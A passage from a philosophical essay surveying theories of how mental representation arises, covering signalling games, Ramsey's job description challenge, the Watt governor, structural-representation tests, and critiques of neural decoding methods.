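Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that none of the main theories can explain how representation began. Wu thinks large language models make the question urgent, because it isn't clear that they ever went through such a beginning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The theories aim to explain states that have a target, that affect later processing because of what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.
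2. At some point, a physical system without such states first came to have them.
3. When we ask a theory how this happened, it relies at some step on a concept that explains anything only if the system is already organised to represent.
4. If we use the same theories to explain that organisation, they rely on a further one, and so on.

Wu concludes that the theories postpone the question instead of answering it. One objection is that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Wu replies that where it stops matters. Geneticists could take genes for granted while explaining heredity, but nobody can explain the first thing that copied itself by appealing to genetic copying.

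Another objection is that premise 1 builds too much into what has to be explained. Wu answers that the premise doesn't require reasoning or anything else sophisticated, and that it describes the kind of state the theories set out to explain. This is a fair answer about having a target. But Wu also requires that the system's own organisation register the failure, in some sense, and teleosemantics has never required that. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is false about the dirt even if nothing in the frog registers the mistake.

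The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no representation, and sees the problem in the idea of a mechanism that *uses* a state to guide behaviour. We can test this by tracing how such a mechanism could evolve. By chance, a mutation in a distant ancestor of the frog connects a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that a passing shadow makes the animal lunge. Some of the lunges catch food, and the animal leaves more offspring, which inherit the connection. Many generations later, the connection exists because earlier lunges fed the animals that made them. According to teleosemantics, the cell's firing now has a function and can be false. At first, though, a muscle simply contracted when a cell fired, and we can describe that without the concept of representation.

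Wu would presumably say that the story describes physical changes without explaining why the firing ends up counting as a representation. Like Hutto and Myin, Wu would then be disputing whether teleosemanticists have the right definition of representation, but that wouldn't show that the definition is circular.

The argument is stronger against anyone who tries to explain the origin of representation by appealing to an interpreter or a user with purposes, since interpreters and users already have thoughts about things. Wu adds that even if content is only an interpretation, we need to know what makes a physical system eligible for one. Egan can answer that the system's states must play the right causal role in some ability. She doesn't claim to explain where interpreters came from.

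The story of the lunging animal depends on the assumption that the cell is a signal and the muscle is what responds to it. Someone could equally call them two parts of a single reflex, with no part that represents anything or reads a representation.

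## What separates a representation from the mechanism that uses it?

We could call the light-sensitive cell in the frog's lunging ancestor a signal or part of a reflex. The animal's wiring is the same either way, so something else has to make one of these descriptions correct. A paper map is clearly a representation, but its reader is a person who understands it, and it is hard to see what could play the reader's role inside an animal's head.

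### A reader who needs a reader

Suppose that a pattern of firing in a rat's brain shows that there is food to the north, and that it is about food only because something in the brain understands it. A regress follows:

1. To understand the pattern, the inner reader has to know that it means food to the north.
2. This knowledge is a state of the reader, and it is about the pattern and the food.
3. By the same rule, the reader's state is about these things only because a further reader understands it.
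4. The further reader needs a state of its own, and so on without end.

Philosophers call such an inner reader a *homunculus*, or little man. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, quotes Dennett's 1978 dilemma about the regress. Dennett argued that nothing is a representation except to someone who interprets it, so psychology can't do without homunculi, but if it uses them, its explanations are either circular or endless.

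Dennett's way out is to replace the intelligent reader with a team of less intelligent ones, to replace each of those with still simpler parts, and to stop at parts that need no intelligence at all. Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine that Shea mentions, shows how this can work. Suppose we want it to list the squares of the whole numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 go up by 3, 5 and 7, and these steps themselves go up by 2 each time. A machine that holds the numbers 16, 7 and 2 can therefore find the next square with two additions:

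7 + 2 = 9

16 + 9 = 25

No part of the machine can multiply 5 by 5. The additions need only wheels with ten positions, which turn one another by the right number of teeth. A few cogs read the stored 7, in the sense that they respond to the position of a wheel and the next step depends on that position. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, stresses that the simpler parts must not deal with representations of the same things as the whole machine does. If one of the wheels had to deal with representations of squares, we would still have to explain how that wheel did so.

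This stops the regress, but a reader that responds only to a vehicle's physical form would respond the same way whether the wheels stood for sheep or shillings, so it can't determine the target by understanding it. Such a reader is also hard to distinguish from any other link in a chain of causes, such as a door that responds to a push. If reading is only responding, every cause is a representation and every effect is its reader. Reading must therefore require more than a causal response but less than a person's understanding.

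### A game with two signals

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game to explain how signals could have meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection, or trial and error, can lead players to a working set of signals even if they understand nothing, so the players can be parts of one animal.

Suppose a light is equally likely to be on an animal's left or right, and the animal scores 1 for turning towards it and 0 for turning away. One part of the animal, the *sender*, responds to the light by going into state A or state B. Another part, the *receiver*, gets no light and turns the animal left or right in response to the sender's state.

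The sender has four possible rules, since it can respond to light on the left with either state, and likewise to light on the right. The receiver also has four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations. In two of these, which Lewis called *signalling systems*, the animal always turns towards the light. One pairs A with left and B with right, and the other does the reverse. In two more combinations, the two rules conflict, and the animal always turns away from the light. In the remaining 12, the sender, the receiver or both always do the same thing, so the animal turns towards the light half the time.

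| Arrangement | Average payoff | Information in the signal |
|---|---|---|
| A signalling system | 1 | 1 bit |
| The same sender, but the receiver always turns left | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A signalling system in which something swaps A and B on the way | 0 | 1 bit |
| The light acts on the muscles directly | 1 | No signal |

Without the signal, the chance that the light is on the left is one half, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The signal removes all of that uncertainty in each of the first three rows, yet the payoff falls from 1 to 0. Success depends on whether the receiver's rule fits the signals that reach it. In the second row, a researcher who recorded the sender's state could work out where the light was, but the animal doesn't use that information.

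The animal in the last row does just as well as the first. We can imagine that its muscles contract when warm, so a light on the left warms the muscles on the left and turns the animal that way. Nothing in this animal seems to stand for the light. So even perfect success at a task can't show that there is a separate representation behind it.

An experimenter can't tell the two animals apart just by interfering with what happens between the light and the turn. If she puts the first animal's sender into state A while the light is on the right, the animal turns left. She can get the same result in the other animal by warming its left muscles with a hot wire, because the warmth of the muscle comes between the light and the turn, just as state A does. Any chain of causes has links in the middle that a researcher can interfere with. The game therefore describes how a separate representation could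 work, but not how to tell which chains contain one.

### What job does a representation do?

Ramsey thinks that most theories of representation skip this problem. They try to explain what gives a state its content, and take for granted that the state is working as a representation. In his example of a compass, the needle's position depends on where magnetic north is, which explains why it indicates north rather than something else. But someone could understand this and still not know what people use a compass for. Its job is to inform them about direction, and for a state inside a brain we have to describe a similar job without anyone there to use it. Ramsey calls this the *job description challenge*.

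He compares a representation to a pump. A biologist who claims that some structure in the body is a pump has to show that it moves material. If it only soaks up a chemical, it is a sponge rather than a pump. In the same way, a theory that treats a state as a representation should describe, in physical or computational terms, how the state does something we can recognise as representing.

By this standard, Ramsey thinks Millikan explains too little, because she appeals to a consumer without making clear what consuming a representation involves inside a brain. He thinks Dretske does explain a job in physical terms, but one that has nothing to do with representing. Dretske's states are *detectors*, which Ramsey calls receptors. A detector goes into a certain state when some condition holds, and then causes something else to happen. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody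 supposes that it represents them. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, adds the example of a gun's firing pin. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone is more likely to have pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because of this connection. Yet a gun doesn't contain a representation of its trigger. On Ramsey's view, detectors in the brain are relays of the same sort. If we call them representations, the theory that minds work by representing things amounts to little more than the claim that minds contain causes.

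Ramsey rejects the idea that scientists can define "representation" as they like, provided their theories work. He imagines a doctor who claims that representations cause disease and turns out to mean viruses and bacteria. Her theory might explain a great deal, but the idea of representation would have no part in it. Rupert disagrees with Ramsey. He thinks that a scientific concept of representation needn't match the everyday one, and that detectors can be genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. That seems reasonable as a policy for psychology, but it makes the difference between a detector in a frog and a firing pin depend on what surrounds them, and leaves unexplained what the detector does that the pin doesn't.

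Ramsey similarly thinks that a network's weights don't represent what it has learned. Researchers often say that what a network has learned is in its weights, because the weights dispose it to respond to each input with a certain pattern of activity. Ramsey calls this "tacit" representation and objects that all sorts of things have dispositions. For example, a rubber ball tends to bounce because of how its molecules hold together, but the molecules don't represent bouncing.

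Morgan thinks this argument depends on a misleading picture of a real representation as something like a word on a page. An ordinary computer may store a document in pieces across its memory, and the pieces make up one document only because of how the processor reads them. If that document counts as a representation, spread-out weights alone don't prevent a network from having one. This is a good answer to the objection about spreading, but it doesn't identify what in the network reads the representation. The computer has a processor that can open one document and then another, whereas a network's weights are themselves part of what turns its inputs into outputs.

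Ramsey concludes that older theories, which described the mind as computing with internal models, did posit representations, but that most theories based on neural networks and neuroscience only use the word. He compares proponents of these newer theories to astronomers who kept believing in solid heavenly spheres after Copernicus had removed the need for them. Morgan objects that many neural network researchers believe a trained network takes on the structure of its task, which would make the network a kind of model too.

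### The angle of an arm

Much of the argument about relays has been about the *governor*, a device that keeps a steam engine's speed steady. James Watt began fitting governors to his engines in the late 1780s. The engine turns an upright spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the top. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the valve closes as the arms rise, which slows the engine, and opens as they fall.

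In a simplified governor whose arms have length *L*, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle at a steady rate of rotation ω satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*L*ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns. Anyone who measured the angle could work out the speed.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle nevertheless represents nothing, and that much of the mind might work the same way. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor takes none of these steps. The speed affects the angle, the angle affects the speed through the valve, and a pair of differential equations describes the whole loop. The formula above also fails whenever the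 speed is changing, because the arms take time to catch up. Van Gelder's test was whether calling a part a representation helps explain how the system works, and *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) quotes this test with approval. We can explain everything the governor does in terms of forces and levers, so he saw no reason to add that the angle stands for the speed.

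Bechtel replied in 1998 that this explanation leaves out why the arms are there. The valve has to open and close according to the engine's speed, and the angle of the arms carries that speed to the valve in a form the linkage can use. In his view, this is what it means to stand in for something. A defender of Bechtel could add that when the arms lag, the valve responds to a speed the engine no longer has, which is a kind of misrepresentation, and that this explains why a poorly built governor can make an engine surge and slow down instead of settling.

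Bechtel seems right that the equations don't decide whether something is a representation. A physicist with enough knowledge could presumably describe the walker's progress through the town in terms of forces, and the map would still be a map. But Bechtel's description of a representation fits many parts of the engine. The spindle transmits the speed to the arms, and the linkage transmits it to the valve, so each of them could be the representation.

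The governor also lacks the separation in Shea's toy machine between a stored value, *t*, and the mechanism that compares it with the machine's position, *r*. Changing *t* alone makes that machine stop somewhere else. No part of the governor stands for the desired speed. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of its load, the length of the governor's arms and the shape of the linkage, so an engineer has to alter the mechanism to change that speed under the same load.

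### Three tests

Several philosophers have looked for a condition that a map in a rat's head meets and a relay doesn't. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) start from the map's resemblance to the maze. Cummins counted such a match as content even if nothing had yet used it, but they require that the match be *exploitable*, meaning that the system's success depends on it. They explain this dependence with James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if, in some circumstances, an intervention on *X* alone would change *Y*. Here *X* is how closely the internal structure matches the target, and *Y* is how well the system does at its task.

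A rat follows the shorter of two sequences of place cells, one with six cells and the other with nine. If an experimenter could rewire the cells so that the longer route went with a sequence of five, the rat would take the longer route. If she instead moved the walls of the maze and left the brain alone, the vehicle (the cell sequences) would stay the same, but it would match the routes less well and the rat would perform worse. This is a good reason to explain the rat's performance partly by the match, and not just by the vehicle.

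Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a closer match helps only up to a point. A very detailed map takes time and energy to use, and one that records every accident of past experience predicts the future poorly. They regard the match as a real cause of success, whereas Egan treats talk of content as a gloss. But the governor also seems to pass their test, because the angle of its arms increases with the engine's speed, and the engine runs unevenly if a stiff hinge spoils this match.

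A stricter test is whether the state can work *offline*, when nothing in the present surroundings is driving it. A rat's place cells pass this test when they fire in the order of a route before the rat sets out. The governor's arms fail it because they can't rise to the height for a given speed unless the engine is running at that speed. Offline use matters for separation because a state that can occur without its usual cause isn't just a stage in that cause's effects. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, combine offline use with three other conditions. The state must match its target in structure and guide what the system does, and the system must be able to detect when the match is poor. For example, a rat that finds a wall where its map shows a path can correct the map.

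The remaining test is about instructions. Ward points out that philosophers have mostly discussed states that describe the world, although neuroscientists also talk about motor commands and goals, which she calls *directive* states. Her equivalent of a mere detector is a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about a particular behaviour. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, but it would be odd to say that the neuron orders the muscle to contract, just as the heart doesn't tell the blood to deliver oxygen.

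Ward compares these cases with a state in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that makes a monkey grasp an object. The monkey may use different fingers or start from a different position, depending on the object's shape and how slippery it is. The state leads to a grasp in each case, by way of different movements. In the same way, a cook who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. According to Ward, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

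- It makes a *specific* contribution to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state would produce small changes in the outcome.
- It is *decouplable* from any particular behaviour, which means that it could bring about the outcome in more than one way.

The requirement that a representation make a specific contribution excludes the parts of the brain that keep us balanced. They help us throw a ball, but they help with almost everything else too, so they don't represent throwing. Decouplability depends on what could happen, so even if a monkey has always grasped things in the same way, its premotor state still qualifies as long as the monkey would have used other fingers after an injury.

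Ward thinks that a representation helps to explain how a system gets the same result in changing conditions. If a state always has the same effect, an ordinary causal explanation is enough. On this basis, she agrees with van Gelder about the governor. The angle of the arms, treated as an instruction to the valve, can open it only by moving the rods between them. By the same reasoning, the sender's state in the signalling game would be just a trigger, since the receiver always responds to A with the same turn.

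Other philosophers look for flexibility elsewhere. Tyler Burge requires it in perception, where a state must register an object's size as the same even though its image grows as the object approaches. Carolyn Price's account of goals, on one reading, requires that a single movement serve different purposes on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium, however simple inside, may whip its tail to reach food at one time and to escape danger at another. By Price's condition, we would then have to credit it with inner instructions without having examined its insides.

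Ward's own test has a problem with counting behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are two behaviours, the heart can move blood in more than one way and is a representation after all. Ward suggests that scientists' interests might determine which differences count, but she sees that a state would then be a representation only relative to an explanation. She also suggests that two behaviours are different if the mechanism that consumes the representation treats them as different. She admits that this may be circular, because the test was supposed to tell us when something is a representation with a consumer.

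A tradition going back to Lewis reverses Ward's view and holds that a signal is more like a command the more tightly it controls what the receiver does. Ward answers that people in this tradition assume from the start that they are dealing with a signal and ask only what kind it is. Her answer seems fair, and it applies to our game, where we called A a signal before we had any reason to. She accepts that her test would deny content to many states that neuroscientists describe as commands, and considers this a needed correction.

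### Do plants and thermostats pass?

Morgan argues that the difference between detectors and internal maps disappears when we define both carefully. A detector that responds in degrees has states whose order matches the order of the things it detects, and this match helps the system succeed. A map, in turn, has to vary with what it maps. Morgan thinks people see a difference because internal models make them think of memory and imagination, which are special. But plants also have structures that meet the definition. Many have a daily clock, a chemical cycle whose stages match the stages of the day. It keeps roughly in step with the sun and works offline, continuing for some days in the dark.

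Morgan concludes that a structural match can't be what makes a representation *mental*, and that we need a richer account of what goes on in memory and planning. He doesn't deny that there are representations, and perhaps the plant's clock is one.

Facchin starts from similar premises but reaches a harsher conclusion. He takes the strictest account he can find, an earlier one by Gładziejewski that includes all four of Lee and Calder's conditions, and argues that at least some detectors satisfy it. Since detectors are only relays, he concludes that meeting the conditions doesn't make anything a representation. For example, a thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends further as the room gets warmer and switches off the heating at 20 degrees. If someone bends the strip so that it is always three degrees ahead, the heating goes off at 17. The match between bending and temperature therefore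 matters to the thermostat's success, much as the map matters to the rat's.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply to Morgan that detectors and systems with maps differ in what controls behaviour. Something must set a detector off, while a system with a map can start the process itself. They also deny that a detector's success depends on a match between structures. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, shows how they could be right, even though the thermostat appears to be a counterexample.

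He considers a cricket that escapes from bats by listening for their ultrasound. Suppose that a cell in its ear fires 50 times faster when there is ultrasound than when there isn't, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. A relation between the cell's states then matches a relation between sounds. Suppose next that a drug makes the cell fire 100 times faster, but it still switches on and off at the right moments. The cricket escapes as well as before, because it only needs each state to occur in the right condition. The relation between the states makes no difference to its escape.

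The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. The strip only has to reach the switch at 20 degrees. If it bent twice as far between 10 and 15 degrees but still reached the switch at 20, the room would be just as comfortable. Bending the strip to switch at 17 changed which state went with which temperature, so it didn't show that the thermostat uses the relations among its states. Artiga thinks that Morgan, Facchin and their opponents have often been talking about different things, because "using a structural match" can mean using the relations among states or just using which state goes with which condition.

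Even a real map in the brain may fail this test. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but they may be arranged this way because short connections save energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would leave the animal's sight as good as before.

### How much work does the match do?

Artiga then makes the definition stricter in steps, and describes a mechanism that meets each version:

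| Requirement added at each step | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses each state | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also uses the relation between states | A bee's association of a colour with nectar |
| Some component responds to that relation | Cells that detect synchronised firing |
| The system performs varied mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
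| The system does this offline | A rat's place cells before a run |

In the bee, experience strengthens the connection between a state for yellow and a state for sugar. The connection is useful because yellow flowers tend to have nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees that learn there will connect pink with nectar and do badly once the paint is gone. The bee succeeds only if the strength of the connection matches something about the world, so the bee uses a relation between its states.

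The example of synchronised firing comes from the puzzle of how the brain keeps track of which colour goes with which shape, given that different cells respond to colour and to shape. One hypothesis is that cells fire in step when they respond to the same object. In an experiment by Andreas Kreiter and Wolf Singer on an awake macaque, two cells fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. If other cells detect when these two fire together, those cells respond to the relation between the two. Artiga notes that the role of these firing rhythms in the brain is still uncertain.

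An insect that remembers how the surroundings looked from a food source compares the stored view with what it sees now, perhaps by subtracting one from the other, and moves to reduce the difference.

According to Artiga, people who base representation on structure face a difficulty whether their definition is weak or strong. The weaker definitions include the cricket's cell and the bee's association, which may be only two linked detectors. The stronger ones exclude these, but then the added requirements, rather than the structure, seem to make something a representation. Thinking about a place where one isn't is a clear case of representing, whatever role a structural match has in it. Detectors also need some kind of match, so if the rat represents the maze in a way that the cricket doesn't represent bats, something other than the match must explain the difference.

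The weakness in this argument is that a structural match and offline use might together make a representation, even though neither does so alone. Artiga partly concedes this weakness by calling the argument an inference to the best explanation. A parked car and a moving car may both have fuel, but the fuel still helps make the moving one go. Likewise, running through a sequence of place cells offline wouldn't help the rat if the sequence didn't match the maze.

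Artiga also worries that the requirements don't naturally go together. A plant's clock works offline without performing varied operations, and the reverse is also possible. A concept that combines the requirements might be like "red and square", which describes real things but not a kind that a science would want to study.

Lee and Calder would presumably not be much troubled by this. They say that their conditions are sufficient for representation, but that there may be other ways to represent and that some thinking may involve no representations at all. They also compare representations with pumps. We call the heart, certain cells and even part of the ocean's carbon cycle pumps because they all move fluids by mechanical action. By that reasoning, a plant or machine that met all four conditions would contain a representation, and our surprise would not be an objection. Facchin would say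 that this begs the question, because he denies that things that meet the conditions do the job of a representation. The two sides seem to rely on different intuitions about what that job is.

For the separation problem, the most important step in Artiga's table requires a component to respond to the relation between states. Nothing else in the bee needs to respond to the strength of the connection between yellow and sugar. Activity passes through the connection more or less easily. The same is true of a network's weight. A unit that receives an activation of 2 through a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to its total, and so does a unit that receives an activation of 1 through a weight of 1. The unit's response depends on the product, so it can't track the weight separately. The bee's connection and the network's weights can represent something if a match that matters to success is enough for representation.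 If a representation needs a reader distinct from itself, they don't, and Ramsey was right about them for a reason that has little to do with dispositions.

The rat's map is supposed to be the clear case of this separation, but Artiga follows Shea in assuming that the rat compares the lengths of its sequences. If some circuit does this, the map and its reader are different parts of the brain, and an experimenter could in principle disturb one without changing the other. But perhaps the sequences unfold at the same time and the first to finish triggers the rat's run. The rat would then still take the shortest route, even though no part of its brain had compared the lengths.

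## Who reads the activity that neuroscientists decode?

A volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner and looks at striped patterns, some tilted left and some right. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in each voxel, which accompany nerve activity. Researchers give part of the data, labelled with the correct tilts, to a simple program, which learns which combination of voxel values goes with each tilt. Then they test the program on the rest of the data without the labels. If it identifies the tilt more often than chance, the researchers have *decoded* the tilt from the volunteer's brain.

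The program is a reader outside the brain. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that most brain imaging implicitly treats the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when neuroscientists should ask what the rest of the cortex receives. In the signalling game, a researcher could use the sender's state to work out where the light was, even if the receiver ignored that state. Real brains are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which part is the receiver or what it responds to. It might respond to how fast cells fire, exactly when they fire, or which ones fire together.

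De-Wit and colleagues describe a temperature gauge that sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs for as long as the current flows. In another, each burst of current switches the heater on if it was off, and off if it was on. A technician who measured only the wire could record the same burst in both designs without knowing whether the room was about to get warmer.

They conclude that objective information does not exist, since information always depends on a receiver. This seems too strong. How closely the current varies with the temperature does not depend on what the heater does. The receiver determines whether that information affects the house.

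### Three levels

*Use and usability* sorts the ways in which scientists talk about representation into three levels:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about. At this level, someone's heart rate represents how excited she is.
2. The state must also be potentially useful. It has to carry information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that some later stage could plausibly use.
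3. Something in the system actually uses the state, so that it affects behaviour, either at once or later by way of memory.

A pattern of brain activity can meet some of these levels without meeting the others. For example, a pattern in the brain of a rat in a maze might carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a format that other circuits could easily use. This information wouldn't help the rat find the cheese, but it might help if the rat decided to climb out. Even then, the pattern might have no effect on what the rat did.

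The levels suit different kinds of research, so the article doesn't treat the third as the correct one. Its authors, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, say there may be no single concept of representation that even they could all agree on. Problems arise when researchers slip from one level to another. For example, they may show only that some activity correlates with a stimulus but call it a representation, which suggests that other parts of the brain use it.

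Like the theories based on correlation, the first level doesn't allow for a state to be wrong about something. Suppose someone puts on glasses that flip the image from left to right, and reaches to the wrong side for a cup. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as they did before. A program trained on her brain activity while she wore the glasses could locate the cup correctly every time she missed it.

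### Does the retina represent cats?

When someone looks at a cat, everything her brain learns about it by sight passes through her retinas. So the signals leaving the retina carry information about what kind of object is in view. But the same cat produces very different signals as it turns or moves, and no simple rule for weighing the signals can separate cats from other things until later stages of the visual system have reworked them.

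Two cells are enough to show how information can be present without being easy to use. Suppose that a cat is in view whenever exactly one of the cells fires, and that there is no cat when both fire or neither does. The two cells together make it certain whether there is a cat. Now take a reader that adds up its weighted inputs (each 1 or 0), like a unit in an artificial network, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To find the cats, it needs

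*w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ, so that it responds to either cell alone;

0 ≤ θ, so that it stays silent when neither fires;

*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ, so that it stays silent when both fire.

The first line implies that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Adding a third cell that fires only when both of the others do makes the task easy. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₃ is then 1 when there is a cat and 0 when there isn't. The third cell adds no information, because its activity depends entirely on the other two, but it puts the information into a format that this kind of reader can use. Neuroscientists call such information *linearly decodable*, and often use linear decodability to test whether a brain area represents something at the second level.

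By that test, the retina doesn't represent cats. But a sufficiently complicated decoder could detect cats from its signals, and the rest of the visual system is such a decoder in anyone who can recognise a cat by sight. *Use and usability* compares the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

The answer therefore depends on where we draw the line between the representation and its reader. If the reader is the whole visual system beyond the retina, the retina's activity is in a format that its reader can and does use. If the reader is only the next group of cells, nothing yet reads the signal as being about cats. Anatomy gives no reason to prefer either line. Most neuroscientists draw the nearer one, and call information "explicit" when a single plausible step of processing would extract it. This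 convention is sensible because otherwise we would have to say that the visual system adds nothing to the retina's activity when it recognises a cat.

### What has the program found?

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the name *decoder's dictum* for the claim that if researchers can decode some information from patterns of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers seldom know which information their decoding program has used. This objection applies even if information does determine content, so it differs from the one philosophers might find obvious, that representing something takes more than carrying information about it.

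Their main example is the decoding of tilt from the primary visual cortex, or V1. Cells there respond to edges at particular angles, and those with similar preferences lie together in columns. In humans, the columns occur at a scale of about 2 mm, while a typical voxel is more than 2 mm across. De-Wit and colleagues mention voxels of 3 mm, each containing something like 40,000 neurons. One would expect such a voxel to contain cells of every preference and to respond equally to every tilt. Yet the decoding works, and researchers have offered at least three explanations:

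- Each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells of one preference than another, and the program adds up many slight differences.
- The way V1 maps the visual field favours some tilts in some places, on a much larger scale than the columns.
- The program is responding to activity produced by the edges of the striped patch and not by its stripes.

Recordings from single cells had shown long before the decoding study that V1 carries information about tilt. The study's conclusion is therefore true, but it may rest on a feature of the data that has little to do with how the brain uses V1.

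More than 90% of the cells in the brain area MT, also called V5, respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet programs decode the direction of motion from fMRI data better in V1 than in MT. Anyone who compared the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1 is more specialized for motion.

A program may also succeed by using a different code from the brain's. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that recovered the binary code for a number from features of its decimal form. The reverse is just as easy. Suppose three cells store the numbers from 0 to 7 in binary, so that the number 5, or 101, makes the first and third cells fire. A program that multiplies the cells' activity by 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results gets 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and it will be right about every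 number. But the third cell only distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, so a circuit that read this cell alone could not tell how large the number was. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the program's success that the cells represent quantity on a smooth scale, as the mercury in a thermometer does.

One defence of decoding is that a program that adds up weighted signals is a fair model of the next stage in the brain, because neurons do something similar. If the program can extract the information, the next stage presumably could too. This justifies preferring simple programs to complicated ones. But de-Wit and colleagues point out a mismatch between the program and V2, the neighbouring area that is the main receiver of signals from V1. The program usually combines voxels from the whole of V1, while each part of V2 gets its input from only a small region of it. So there may be no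 cell in V2 that could do the same sum.

Another reply is that decoding researchers never believed the dictum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), who work on these methods, say that a pattern represents information only if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This condition is close to philosophers' definitions and puts their view at the third level. But even if researchers reject the dictum, the inference is still unjustified, because a program's accuracy doesn't measure what a pattern is for.

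Some researchers avoid the problem by drawing a different conclusion. Some have shown people objects off to one side and decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze, where nothing had appeared. They took this as evidence that other areas send signals back to V1, which needn't mean that V1 represents the shapes. In other cases the experimenter is the intended reader, as when doctors use a scan to find out whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

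### A map that the patient can't use

V1 has a map-like layout, so a scientist can look at a scan and see roughly where an object was, but this doesn't mean the patient can. De-Wit and colleagues describe a woman known as DF, whose brain damage left her with such a map but severely impaired her ability to judge where objects are relative to one another. Another patient, AG, is blind in a large part of the visual field, yet AG's maps look normal in their general layout.

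The damage in these cases may have removed whatever reads the layout and left the layout itself intact, so they don't prove that the layout is useless in a healthy brain. If so, they are clear examples of a pattern that only a scientist reads.

Failure to decode a signal is also a poor guide to whether the brain uses it. In one study of a face-selective area, individual neurons fired differently for different faces, but a program could not use fMRI data to tell the faces apart. The neurons that responded most to each face were probably spread so evenly that every voxel contained much the same mixture. Scientists can therefore miss a signal that the cortex uses, as well as decode one that it doesn't.

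### When the animal gets it wrong

One way to look for an inner reader is to compare the activity with mistakes. If behaviour depends on a pattern, the person or animal should be more likely to make a mistake on trials where the pattern is poor.

In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked people to say which of three kinds of shape they had seen. The shapes could be decoded from activity in several brain areas. In the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, the pattern contained enough information to tell the shapes apart only when the person had categorised the shape correctly. In the earlier visual areas that map the visual field, the quality of the pattern was unrelated to whether the person answered correctly. They concluded that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that a program can decode.

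De-Wit and colleagues call this an important advance but doubt that anything in the brain literally combines voxels from across the lateral occipital cortex, as the program did. The result for the early areas is also hard to interpret, because the patterns there might play no part in recognising shapes, or they might be a necessary stage that works equally well whether or not later processing goes wrong.

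The answer can also depend on which behaviour we choose. Williams and his colleagues found the connection with performance in one part of the lateral occipital cortex, LO, but not in another, pFs. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* reports the opposite for a different measure. Patterns in pFs matched how similar the shapes looked to people, while patterns in LO did not. Both studies may be right if sorting shapes into broad categories depends on one area and noticing fine differences depends on the other.

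Errors alone are weak evidence that an animal relies on the cells being recorded. In *A continuum of invariant sensory and behavioral-context perceptual coding*, a study of monkeys, 1,253 cells in a touch area carried less information about a stimulus when the monkey answered wrongly. We would expect this if the monkey relied on those cells, but also if its attention had wandered and every touch area had become less reliable, including areas that had no effect on the answer.

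### The information that counts twice

According to *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity from two-photon calcium imaging*, most studies examine either how neural activity reflects the stimulus or how it predicts behaviour, and treat these as separate problems. *Intersection information*, which Stefano Panzeri and co-authors discussed in 2017, combines the two by measuring how much of the stimulus information in the activity also informs the animal's choice.

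Suppose an animal has to report whether a stimulus is on the left or the right, and both sides are equally likely. Researchers record two features of its brain activity. Feature A, perhaps the number of times a cell fires, matches the stimulus on 75% of trials. Feature B, perhaps the timing of the first few spikes, matches it on 90%. But whenever the two features disagree, the animal reports the side indicated by A.

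If the features make their errors independently, they agree on

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

or 70% of trials. On those trials the animal presumably makes the choice that both features indicate, so overall it always follows A and is right 75% of the time. A decoder that used B would do much better than the animal.

In the notation used earlier for horses and cows, A carries 1 − H(0.75) = 0.19 bits about the stimulus and B carries 1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits. A matches the choice on every trial, so it carries a full bit about the choice. B matches the choice on 70% of trials, so it carries 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits.

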